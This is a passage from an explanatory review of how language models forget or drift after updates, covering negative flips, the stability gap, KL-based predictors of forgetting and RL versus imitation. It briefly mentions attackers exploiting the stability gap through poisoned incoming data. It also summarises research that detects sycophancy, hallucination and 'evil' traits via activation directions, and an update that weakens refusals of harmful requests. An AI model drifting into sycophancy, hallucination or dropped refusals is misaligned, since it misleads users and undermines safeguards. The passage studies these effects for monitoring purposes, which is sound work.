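Losses were often heaviest in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B gained 49.2% of the open-ended maths problems but lost 29.0% of the culture questions. After instruction tuning, the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model lost 23.4% of the knowledge questions, compared with 8.0% overall. But this finding is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general, because the culture category contains only two sets of questions, one about sports and one about film recommendations, and the knowledge category includes an object-counting test.

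Flat averages hid real changes. When Qwen2.5 7B received further training on code, its chance-corrected score in logic barely moved, from 52.5% to 51.9%, yet it stopped answering 9.5% of the questions correctly (lost) and started answering another 9.7% correctly (gained). OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, went from 62.1% to 62.8% overall, but it lost 8.4% and gained 9.7%, and its culture score fell by almost half.

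A small loss can also be a large part of what a model knew. After further training on code, the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model lost correct answers on 10.0% of the open-ended maths problems, which is on the border between low and moderate forgetting. It had solved only 18.7% of the problems beforehand, so it lost more than half of its correct answers. Harmon and colleagues therefore report the share solved before training, which is the most a model can lose, next to each score. They also caution that a wrong answer after training does not prove the knowledge is gone, because some models only stopped giving answers in the form the test required.

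### Negative flips

A new error can do more damage than an old one when people and programs rely on the answer being right. Suppose the company's staff know that the assistant is unreliable on tax questions but good on travel, so they check only its tax answers. An update that fixes ten tax answers and breaks ten travel answers leaves the average unchanged, but the new errors are in answers that nobody checks.

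A negative flip is an answer that was right in the old version of a model and wrong in the new one. Harmon and colleagues' right-to-wrong change is the same event, but the term "negative flip" comes from work on software releases, where the new model may be a replacement with a different design. Yan and colleagues formalised it for image classifiers in 2021.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that had to learn additional categories. With ordinary training, the error rate on the old ImageNet categories rose only from 25.6% to 28.4%, but 9.2% of the images went from right to wrong while about 6.3% went from wrong to right. In another comparison, the new classifier had a lower error rate on the old categories than the old classifier did, at 22.3%, yet 6.1% of the images still went from right to wrong.

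A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so fewer images can flip from right to wrong. Ricci and colleagues therefore also report a relative rate. The old classifier got 74.5% of the images right, and the new one got 28.4% wrong. If the new classifier's errors had fallen at random, regardless of what the old one got right, about 21% of the images would have flipped to wrong (74.5% × 28.4%). The actual rate was 9.2%, which is 43% of that. Training designed to preserve the old classifier's margins of confidence cut the flips to about 6%, and one version did so with almost no change in the overall error rate.

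The term "negative flip rate" has two meanings. Ricci and colleagues report negative flips as a share of all test images, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, report them as a share of the questions the old model answered correctly. By Sheng and Lu's definition, the 9.2% would be 12.3%.

Sheng and Lu looked for negative flips, which are questions that an older model answers correctly and its successor gets wrong, between successive public releases of language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, but Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old models each solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of those.

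Sheng and Lu found that the new model's confidence best predicted which answers would flip on multiple-choice questions and simple maths. For harder maths and code, measures of how far the old and new models' probabilities differed more often added useful information. No measure they tried worked best for every task or every update. Retesting only the answers in which the old model had been least confident would miss some of the flips.

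A flip is a crude measure of how much a policy has changed. Sheng and Lu took each model's most probable output at every step, so a fall in the probability of a right answer from 0.51 to 0.49 could count as a flip, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would not. They note that Cacioli (2026) prefers asking each question many times and testing whether the change exceeds the usual variation. This takes more computation but would distinguish a real loss from a near-tie.

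### Between one checkpoint and the next

Most experiments on continual learning test a model only after it finishes each task. De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step and found that performance on old tasks often dropped sharply just after a new task began, then partly recovered. They called this the stability gap.

In one experiment, an image classifier learned 100 categories in 20 tasks of five. It used replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the training on new ones. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. De Lange and colleagues also recorded its lowest accuracy on each earlier task after learning that task. The average of these lows, which they call min-ACC, was 0.5%. Testing only once every 1,000 steps gave a min-ACC of 3.6%, because it missed the deepest drops.

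The gap was larger when the tasks were less alike. Another network learned to read handwritten digits, then the same digits at two further rotations. When the researchers increased each rotation from 10° to 80°, the final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but min-ACC fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

The gap remains even if the model keeps all its old data and trains on every task together, according to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023). This can happen in the two-weight model from earlier if it starts from the old solution, (1, 0), and trains on both tasks at every step. The old task's gradient is zero at first, so only the new task moves the weights. The old answer drops from 1 to 0.9 after one step and 0.71 after eight. By then the old task's gradient is large enough to reverse the drop. The old answer climbs to 0.94 after 50 steps and 0.99 after 100, as the weights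 approach the shared solution, (1, −1), so a test at the end of training would miss the earlier forgetting.

De Lange and colleagues explain replay this way, and they give a similar explanation for methods that penalise changes to the model's weights or outputs. At the start of a new task nothing has changed, so the penalty has no effect. The explanation fits less well for a method that blocks any step that would raise the error on stored examples. That method does not depend on the size of the old gradient, but it showed an even larger gap than replay on the digit tasks.

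The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents to balance a pole in three tasks. The tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each rotated the agent's measurements differently. The agents kept full access to all earlier tasks and practised each one equally. With all four algorithms, over 50 runs each, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one task switch and then recovered at least in part.

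Pusch and colleagues also tested policies whose weights lie on the straight line between the weights at the end of one task and those at the end of the next. For two of the algorithms, these policies performed about as well on the first task as the checkpoints at either end. The drop therefore came from the route that training took, and the straight line was a better one. The same is true in the two-weight model, where the old answer stays at 1 along the straight line from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

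These experiments used small networks and simple tasks, so they do not show how deep the gap would be in a large language model. The gap matters most for a system that serves users while it learns. De Lange and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled some of the incoming data could cause a sudden shift to make the system fail temporarily. If a company trains a separate copy and releases only the finished checkpoint, users don't experience the drop, though training may still use computation to relearn what the model already knew.

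## How is drift measured when the old behaviour cannot be listed?

An accuracy table needs a column for every skill the developer wants to keep. This is possible for a robot arm whose task has four stages. But a general language model can translate, debug code, draw tables and refuse dangerous requests, and nobody has a complete list of what it does, let alone a test for each item.

Researchers have therefore looked for a proxy that is easy to measure after every update and tracks losses of old behaviour that nobody has tested for. One option is to compare the outputs of the old and new checkpoints, which requires prompts but no reference answers. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) bases a general theory of forgetting on how consistent a learner's behaviour stays across updates. To apply this idea, a developer still has to choose which prompts to use and how to turn the comparison into a number.

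### Measuring on the new task

Much of the recent debate concerns an answer from Shenfeld and colleagues. They take inputs from the new task only and compute

D_new = mean, over new-task inputs x, of KL( π_old(· | x) ‖ π_new(· | x) ).

Their empirical law is that forgetting follows D_new, whatever the training method or its settings. D_new uses KL(old ‖ new), which they call forward KL, and they call KL(new ‖ old) reverse KL.

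Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to changes in a model's outputs on its old tasks. A developer can't measure those changes for a general model because it has too many old tasks to collect, but she always has the new task's inputs. The company's engineers would put questions about travel and leave to both checkpoints and measure the divergence between the answers. They would use it to estimate how much the assistant's coding, tables and refusals had suffered, without testing any of them. It is not obvious that divergence on the new task should predict forgetting on the old ones.

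### Even and odd digits

Testing the law properly takes hundreds of training runs, which would be very expensive with language models. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a small version of the problem called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs one of ten labels, 0 to 9. The label is correct if it and the digit are both even or both odd. The network also learns FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a flag in the input marks which task each picture belongs to.

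The researchers trained the network on 500 pictures from each task, choosing the digit labels at random from the correct ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

The task has many correct solutions, and some are much further from the starting policy than others. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02, so it is right 90% of the time. An update then raises this to 99%. If the update raises each even label to 0.198, the forward KL is 0.14 nats. If it instead gives the label 0 a probability of 0.95 and the other even labels 0.01 each, the network is right just as often, but the forward KL is 2.01 nats.

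A derivation in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the two parts of this figure. If z is the old probability of a correct answer and α the new one, the change in the success rate alone contributes

z · ln(z/α) + (1 − z) · ln((1 − z)/(1 − α)),

which is 0.14 nats here. The other 1.87 nats come from rearranging probability among the correct answers, which the new task did not require.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network in five ways, which included two sets of fixed labels. In one set, every even digit was labelled 0 and every odd digit 1. In the other, even digits were labelled 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Two more methods used RL, with and without a penalty on KL divergence. By varying the learning rate and including checkpoints from the middle of training, the researchers got about 500 results per method. When they plotted forgetting against forward KL, the results lay along a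 single curve, even though the two sets of fixed labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

The fifth method tested the law directly. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting policy, and trained it by imitation on those. If divergence determines forgetting, this network should forget the least, and it did, even compared with the RL runs. This is better evidence than the fitted curve, because the researchers changed the divergence deliberately and the forgetting changed with it.

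They also examined individual training steps and found that those that moved the policy further on the digits tended to point more in the direction that raised the error on clothing. This links the law to the dot product of the gradients but does not explain why the two go together.

### Which measurements predicted forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared forward KL with other possible predictors of forgetting by fitting a quadratic curve to each. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

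| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(old ‖ new) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(new ‖ old) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between the outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, squared changes scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Internal activity, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
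| Internal activity, L2 distance | 0.55 |

Total variation is the measure used earlier for churn in policies that give probabilities. Fisher information measures how strongly the outputs react to each weight, so scaling by it gives changes in sensitive weights more importance. The scaled measure did better than the plain sum, but far worse than comparing the outputs themselves.

Another idea was that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the seemingly unchanged weights to bfloat16, a number format too coarse to record very small changes. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged.

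Output measures clearly did better than weight measures in this network. The difference between the two directions of KL is less clear, since they are only 0.03 apart. The comparison used one small network and one old task, so it can't show whether the same curve would fit a different old task.

The fit was looser in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or using software tools, and measured how much its accuracy fell on unrelated benchmarks. Fitting that drop against forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the fit's errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it can't distinguish noise from a cause that the law leaves out.

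### Checks by other groups

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured the same divergence on language models trained for instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. Across all their models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

The detailed results for two small models only partly fit the law that forgetting increases with KL. In all six combinations of model and task, the RL run had both the lowest KL and the smallest loss on other tasks. The other two runs used supervised fine-tuning, one on answers from a larger model and the other on the model's own earlier answers. Of these two, the run with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six combinations, contrary to the law.

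KL was a worse guide to forgetting when comparing different tasks. A Llama model trained on Countdown with RL had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks, while a Qwen model trained on general knowledge with its own earlier answers had a KL of only 3.0 and lost 14 points. If these KL figures are totals over whole answers, as their size suggests, longer answers may explain some of the difference. Either way, a developer could not apply a KL threshold from one task to another.

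Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found no consistent relationship. They trained two language models on news-style or biomedical documents, using several methods, and measured the KL per token on those documents. Its correlation with losses in instruction following and maths ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. But each correlation came from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The results therefore don't confirm the law, but they aren't strong evidence against it.

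Padmanabhan and colleagues also compared each of these models with its base version, the model as it was before its developers trained it to follow instructions and reason. The skills that had improved most in that training, such as maths, coding and instruction following, were generally the ones that the new documents damaged most. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. A single KL figure can't show which skills are at risk, so a developer with time for only a few tests might start with the skills that had improved most.

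### A limit on the loss

Luo and colleagues argue that divergence should be measured on old-task inputs, not on new-task inputs as in D_new, because forgetting is a change in behaviour on the old tasks. In support, they prove that KL on the old task limits how much performance the model can lose there. New-task KL can substitute for old-task KL only when the two kinds of input are sufficiently close.

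For a given old-task prompt, P is the old policy's distribution over whole answers, Q is the new policy's, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, B is 1.

The proof begins with the total variation between P and Q,

TV = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

TV is also the most that the probability of any set of answers can differ between the two policies. The average reward can therefore differ by at most B · TV. In the table example, the probability of a table fell from 0.9 to 0.6, so TV is 0.3. If a table earns 1 and prose earns 0, the average reward also falls by 0.3.

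Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then connects total variation to KL:

TV ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 ).

In the example, the forward KL is 0.226 nats, so the right-hand side is √0.113 ≈ 0.34, slightly more than the true value of 0.3.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The KL between whole answers is therefore the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the partial answers the old policy would write. If answers have up to H tokens and D_old is the mean KL per token, the total is H · D_old.

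The last step is to average over prompts. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality), so for the task as a whole

loss on the old task ≤ B · √( H · D_old / 2 ).

The limit is very loose for long answers. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and is either right or wrong. With a mean KL of 0.0001 nats per token, the formula allows accuracy to fall by up to √0.05 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points. At 0.002 nats per token or more, the limit is at least 1, so the formula no longer rules out any fall in accuracy.

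The limit is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the whole change moves probability from right answers to wrong ones. Most real changes are partly changes of wording, which add to the KL but need not lower accuracy. So although a small enough D_old guarantees a small loss of accuracy, a large one does not show that the model has forgotten anything.

### Which inputs to measure on

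The two-weight model from earlier shows how both sides of this dispute can be partly right. In that model, the answer to the old input, (1, 0), always moves half as far as the answer to the new input, (1, 1), so we can predict the change in the old answer by measuring only the new one.

But the ratio depends on the old input. With an old input of (1, −1), the old answer would not move, and with (3, 1), it would move twice as far as the new one. A relationship that holds across many runs on one pair of tasks may therefore fail for another pair. This is consistent with the nearly perfect curve in ParityMNIST and the much weaker results across varied language tasks, but we can't conclude from a linear model that this dependence is the cause.

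The evidence for new-task KL comes from a large controlled experiment on a small network and weaker correlations in language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The measure often ranks training methods correctly, but it gives no guarantee about a skill nobody has tested. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the relationship behaves in the largest models.

The guarantee for old-task KL is a theorem, but it is too loose to predict how large a loss will be when answers are long. Luo and colleagues also measured old-task KL directly in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Their own training method kept it much lower than the RL algorithm GSPO did, and the models trained with it forgot less. This is consistent with their argument, but comparing two methods can't show how closely forgetting follows old-task KL.

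They also tested the RL algorithm GRPO with and without its optional penalty on KL divergence, measured on the new task. They conclude that the penalty fails to limit forgetting, but their figures suggest that it reduced forgetting without reliably producing a better model. In the model with 2 billion weights, average accuracy on each task just after learning it was 48.8% with the penalty and 55.9% without. By the end of training, the averages had fallen to 42.3% and 44.3%. The penalised model lost 6.5 points instead of 11.6, but it had learned less and finished lower. In the 4-billion-weight model, the penalty also reduced the drop in accuracy, and the final average was higher with it. Forgetting may have been lower in both penalised models because there was less new learning to lose.

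Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a similar limit using reverse KL on held-out prompts, meaning prompts from tasks the model did not train on. Their limit is twice as large as Luo and colleagues' for the same divergence. In their experiments, they measured KL on prompts from the new task instead. Forgetting rose with this KL, but their theorem doesn't explain that result because it only covers KL on held-out prompts.

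*Denser ≠ Better* explicitly assumes that KL divergence is linked to forgetting among policies that do equally well on the new task, so its conclusions about forgetting hold only where that link does.

### Estimating KL from sampled answers

Nobody can add up the KL over every possible answer, because a language model can write far too many. The definition offers a way round this. KL(old ‖ new) is the average of

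ln π_old(y | x) − ln π_new(y | x)

over answers y that the old policy writes. The engineers can sample answers from the old checkpoint, compute the probability of each answer under both checkpoints, and average the differences in the logarithms. For reverse KL, they would sample from the new checkpoint and swap the two terms.

In the table example, each sampled table contributes ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.405, and each piece of prose contributes ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.386. A sample of nine tables and one piece of prose averages 0.226, the exact KL. About a third of samples of ten from the old assistant would be all tables, giving an estimate of 0.405. A sample of five tables and five pieces of prose would give a negative estimate, although the true KL can't be negative. With 100 samples, the typical error is about 0.05.

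Engineers can reduce the noise by using the model's full list of next-token probabilities. At each position in a sampled answer, they compute the exact KL between the two checkpoints' next-token distributions, then average over positions. The remaining noise comes only from sampling the answers. Luo and colleagues measured old-task KL this way. They took prompts from each earlier task and generated the answers with the checkpoint saved at the end of that task.

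The source of the text also matters. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured KL on documents that neither checkpoint had written. This takes less compute because neither checkpoint has to generate answers, but it tests how the model continues text it didn't write, which may not match how it behaves when it writes its own.

Sampling can also miss rare behaviour. If the old policy gave a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, 100 samples have about a 90% chance of containing none. If the new policy has stopped giving that answer, the exact forward KL would reflect the loss, but most estimates from 100 samples would not.

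The choice of prompts has an even larger effect. Suppose one request in 1,000 to the company assistant is harmful, and an update lowers the probability that it refuses such a request from 0.99 to 0.5. The forward KL on those requests alone is 0.64 nats, which is easy to detect, but they add only about 0.0006 nats to the average over all requests. A slight change of phrasing that adds 0.05 nats to every other reply would hide this. If the engineers measured only on questions about travel and leave, as the new-task law suggests, the figure would not include the refusals.

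It therefore makes sense to measure KL separately for each kind of prompt that matters, such as harmful requests, code and requests for tables. Somebody still has to think of the categories, which is part of the original problem, but the engineers need only example prompts of each kind, without answer keys. They can read the answers where the divergence is largest to judge whether the change does harm.

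### Measurements inside the network

Engineers can also look for drift in a network's activations, the numbers its units compute between input and output. They give both checkpoints the same input and measure the distance between the two sets of activations. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance predicted forgetting poorly in ParityMNIST, because the curve relating distance to forgetting was different for each training method.

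One reason may be that a network can change a lot internally without behaving differently. If an update doubles a unit's activation and halves the weights that carry it to the next layer, the distance grows but the output stays the same. A small internal change can also have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it.

Some measures avoid part of this problem by comparing the relationships between inputs instead of the raw numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues gave a language model random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after further training, and checked whether paragraphs that had similar activations before training still had similar activations afterwards. On this measure, where 1 means the same pattern, a model trained with RL scored 0.94 and one trained by imitation scored 0.56, although both reached similar accuracy on the new task. The imitation-trained model also forgot more, which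 suggests that the score may be related to forgetting. However, the researchers tested whether KL predicts forgetting across many runs and did not do the same for this score.

Distance also leaves out the direction of a change, which may show what kind of behaviour is changing. Researchers can find a direction for a trait by collecting answers that display it and answers that don't. They average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a list of numbers that points from the absence of the trait towards its presence. To measure an update, they average the activations of the old and new checkpoints on the same prompts and compute

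shift = (new average − old average) · v / |v|,

where |v| is the length of v.

For example, in a network with two units, let v be (3, 4), which has length 5. An update that moves the average activations by (0.6, 0.8) produces a shift of (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4)/5 = 1. An update that moves them by (0.8, −0.6) produces a shift of (0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4)/5 = 0, although a distance measure would give both updates the same value.

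Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested this idea in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using directions for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on data that encouraged these traits or contained various kinds of mistakes. They measured each model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. How far training shifted these activations along a trait's direction correlated with how strongly the trained model displayed that trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

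Shifts along one trait's direction also correlated with the other traits, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, so a large shift is better evidence that something has changed than of which trait changed. Much of the training data was designed to produce bad behaviour, and the small drift from an ordinary update may be harder to detect. Engineers must also name a trait before they can find its direction, so the method can't detect a change they haven't thought of.

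## Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

In the second half of 2025, three groups reported that language models forget less after reinforcement learning (RL) than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of imitation. Lai and colleagues published *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* in July, Shenfeld and colleagues followed in September, and Chen and colleagues in October. The groups gave different reasons for the result. The reason matters to developers who can't use RL, because they may be able to get the same protection another way. In 2026, other researchers found settings in which models also forget a good deal after RL.

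### Comparing models that have learned the same amount

A model that learns little also forgets little, so a fair comparison must use models that do equally well on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its accuracy on old ones, then compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

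They trained the Qwen2.5 model described earlier on maths, chemistry or tool use, then tested its old skills on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. They also taught a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can in a simulator, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

For the language model, they used GRPO, an RL algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt (64 here) and makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training included no penalty for moving away from the old policy.

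The RL models improved on the new tasks with almost no change on the old benchmarks, whereas the imitation models lost old skills as they gained new ones. The difference was greatest in maths, where even a small gain from imitation came with a sharp loss of old skills. In chemistry and tool use, the imitation models kept some of their old ability until their accuracy on the new task became high. When the researchers repeated the chemistry imitation runs with larger models of 7 and 14 billion weights, the models started with better general skills but still lost a substantial part of them in reaching high accuracy on the new task.

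In these experiments, the imitation models learned from other systems' answers. DeepSeek R1 wrote the maths solutions, GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and a different robot policy supplied the movements. The RL models learned from their own attempts, so RL's advantage could come from the reward or from the source of the answers.

### The source of the answers

RL also uses wrong answers. GRPO lowers the probability of answers that fail, while SFT only raises the probability of its examples. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to this use of wrong answers. *Denser ≠ Better* gives a broader account of the same work, in which reward-guided updates limit how far the policy moves, even without an explicit penalty.

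To separate the two possible causes, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. SimPO takes a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, both from a source other than the model, and trains the model to make the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one.

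GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which both used the model's own answers, performed much like each other, and SimPO performed much like SFT. Wrong answers therefore don't explain the difference in forgetting, because GRPO and SimPO would then have forgotten least. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce also reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with a smaller KL divergence from the old policy. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the advantage to on-policy data.

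A penalty on KL divergence doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Luo and colleagues note that both Chen's group and Lai's found it had a limited role. They also write that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credit such a penalty, but Shenfeld's language and robot experiments didn't use one.

The four-way test covered one task and one small language model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. But it does show that "RL or imitation" is a poor way to divide the methods, because 1–0 Reinforce is a form of imitation and caused about as little forgetting as GRPO.

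On-policy data may not be essential for limiting forgetting. The ParityMNIST network that forgot least, described earlier, imitated labels that kept it close to the old policy. Another network imitated labels from an RL-trained network and matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both learned from labels they had not produced themselves. Forgetting seems to depend on how close the final policy is to the old one, and sampling from the current policy is a practical way to keep it close. A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to work out the closest correct ones exactly.

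### Why reward can keep a policy close

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant a question with two acceptable replies, one short and one long. The assistant gives the short reply with probability 0.4, the long one with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.5. If the engineers sample many replies and discard the wrong ones, 80% of the remainder are short and 20% are long. A policy with these probabilities, (0.8, 0.2, 0), never gives a wrong reply and keeps the original 4:1 ratio of short to long replies.

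Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that are always right, this policy has the smallest KL(new ‖ old). Here the value is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the engineers instead train the assistant to imitate a manual that always uses the long reply, it ends at (0, 1, 0). That policy is also always right, but its KL(new ‖ old) is ln 10, about 2.30 nats. Both good replies earn the same reward, but imitating the manual also trains the assistant to prefer the long one, which the task doesn't require.

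Their main theorem extends this to training. With a reward of 0 or 1, they show that RL can be seen as repeatedly sampling answers from the current policy and fitting the policy to the ones with reward 1. Under certain conditions, this process converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(new ‖ old) among those the model can represent.

Real networks don't meet all the proof's conditions. The proof requires the set of possible policies to have a particular mathematical shape, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's policies generally lack it. The proof also assumes that each round fits the filtered answers exactly, or with errors small enough to have a finite total, but an ordinary training step fits them only partially.

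This can change the balance between good answers. Suppose the assistant in the example has a separate adjustable score for each reply and converts these scores into probabilities. One step of RL with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities from (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) to about (0.497, 0.107, 0.396). Both good replies become more likely, but the short one gains more, so the ratio between them moves from 4:1 to about 4.6:1. Over many steps, the rarer good reply can start to lose probability even though it always earns full reward. RL may therefore stay closer to the old policy than imitation does, but still not find the closest solution.

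The theorem concerns KL(new ‖ old), but KL(old ‖ new) predicted forgetting slightly better in ParityMNIST. The theorem can't simply be restated with KL(old ‖ new), because that divergence is infinite for every policy that is always right if the old policy sometimes made mistakes.

The gap is smaller for policies that still make some errors. Among all policies with a given success rate, the same one minimises KL in both directions. It keeps the old policy's relative probabilities within the right answers and within the wrong ones. If a network can't represent this policy exactly, different policies may minimise KL in each direction, and the theorem doesn't show that RL finds the one with the smaller KL(old ‖ new).

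### Two ways to lose an old behaviour

Chen and colleagues also studied a simplified model in which a policy is a mixture of old and new behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses this model mathematically. The learner produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. It can forget by mass forgetting, in which β falls to zero, or by old-component drift, in which the old behaviour remains but changes. An assistant that stops drawing tables shows mass forgetting, while one that still draws them but muddles the columns shows old-component drift.

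In their analysis, imitation minimises KL(data ‖ model), and the data contain only new behaviour. If the old and new outputs never overlap, the error includes the term ln(1/(1 − β)), where β is the share of probability the model gives to the old behaviour. This term is 0.36 when β is 0.3 and 0.11 when β is 0.1, and it is zero only when β is zero. Training therefore keeps reducing the old behaviour, even if the model had learned it perfectly.

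They represent RL as minimising KL(model ‖ target), where the target is a mixture containing a share α of old behaviour. In the best solution, the model's own share of old behaviour, β, equals α, so the old behaviour survives. If the old behaviour is already correct, training can disturb it only to the extent that old and new outputs overlap. If those outputs follow bell curves of the same shape, the upper limit on this disturbance includes the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2, 0.14 at 4 and 0.01 at 6.

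The comparison is uneven, however, because only the RL target contains the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that imitation also keeps the old behaviour if the training data include some of it. Conversely, minimising KL(model ‖ target) would also drive β to zero if the target contained only new behaviour. The mass-forgetting result therefore depends more on what the target contains than on the direction of the KL. A penalty for leaving the old policy can put old behaviour into an RL target, but this can't explain the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who used no such penalty in their main experiments.

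The model also has no prompts, so old and new behaviour compete as answers to the same request. This fits the loss of tables reasonably well, because prose replaces them. It is less helpful for explaining why training on leave rules might damage an assistant's coding, because coding prompts are entirely different.

### A harder sequence of tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier experiments made RL look better than it is. Lai and colleagues tested a model on datasets published two to seven years before the model, so it may have seen similar material before the experiment. Another study relied on a single jigsaw task.

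Their own benchmark, MRCL, is the five-task sequence mentioned earlier. It covers navigation, financial charts, medical questions, maths and puzzles, and all the datasets date from May to October 2025. The researchers chose tasks on which the model started with low scores and gave the correct answers relatively low probability. They trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the tasks in turn, using SFT, GRPO or GSPO, a later RL algorithm related to GRPO. The runs in this table had no KL penalty.

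| Weights | Method | Average just after each task (%) | Average at the end (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| 2 billion | GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2 billion | GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 billion | SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| 4 billion | GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| 8 billion | SFT | 62.6 | 42.6 | 20.0 |
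| 8 billion | GRPO | 66.1 | 56.6 | 9.5 |
| 8 billion | GSPO | 69.4 | 55.6 | 13.8 |

RL clearly forgets here, but SFT forgets roughly one and a half to two times as much at every size. GSPO also learned more than SFT in all three models, so having less to forget can't explain its smaller loss.

Navigation accounts for more than half of each 4-billion-weight model's loss. The SFT model scored 72.8% on navigation just after training on it, but 5.7% at the end of the sequence. The GSPO model fell from 85.9% to 43.2%. The methods rank in the same order without this very fragile task. On the other three tasks that the models had time to forget, the average loss was 15.1 points with SFT, 9.3 with GSPO and 7.8 with GRPO.

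The models also lost skills they had before the sequence. On the 11 other benchmarks mentioned earlier, the 4-billion-weight model lost 14.6 points after SFT, 8.6 after GSPO and 6.4 after GRPO.

Adding a KL penalty on the current task to GRPO reduced forgetting in two of these models but improved the final average in only one. The 4-billion-weight model learned almost as much with the penalty as without it, and its final average was 3.7 points higher. The 2-billion-weight model's final average was 2.0 points lower. Most of its shortfall in learning came from navigation, where it reached 25.9% with the penalty and 54.8% without it. A penalty that preserves old behaviour in one model may therefore prevent another from learning a difficult task. Luo and colleagues give no such result for the 8-billion-weight model.

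RL's advantage is harder to see in released models. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between RL and imitation in these models, but the models differed in so many other ways that they could easily have missed one. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't predict how much a model has forgotten just from knowing which method was used to train it.

### Self-distillation

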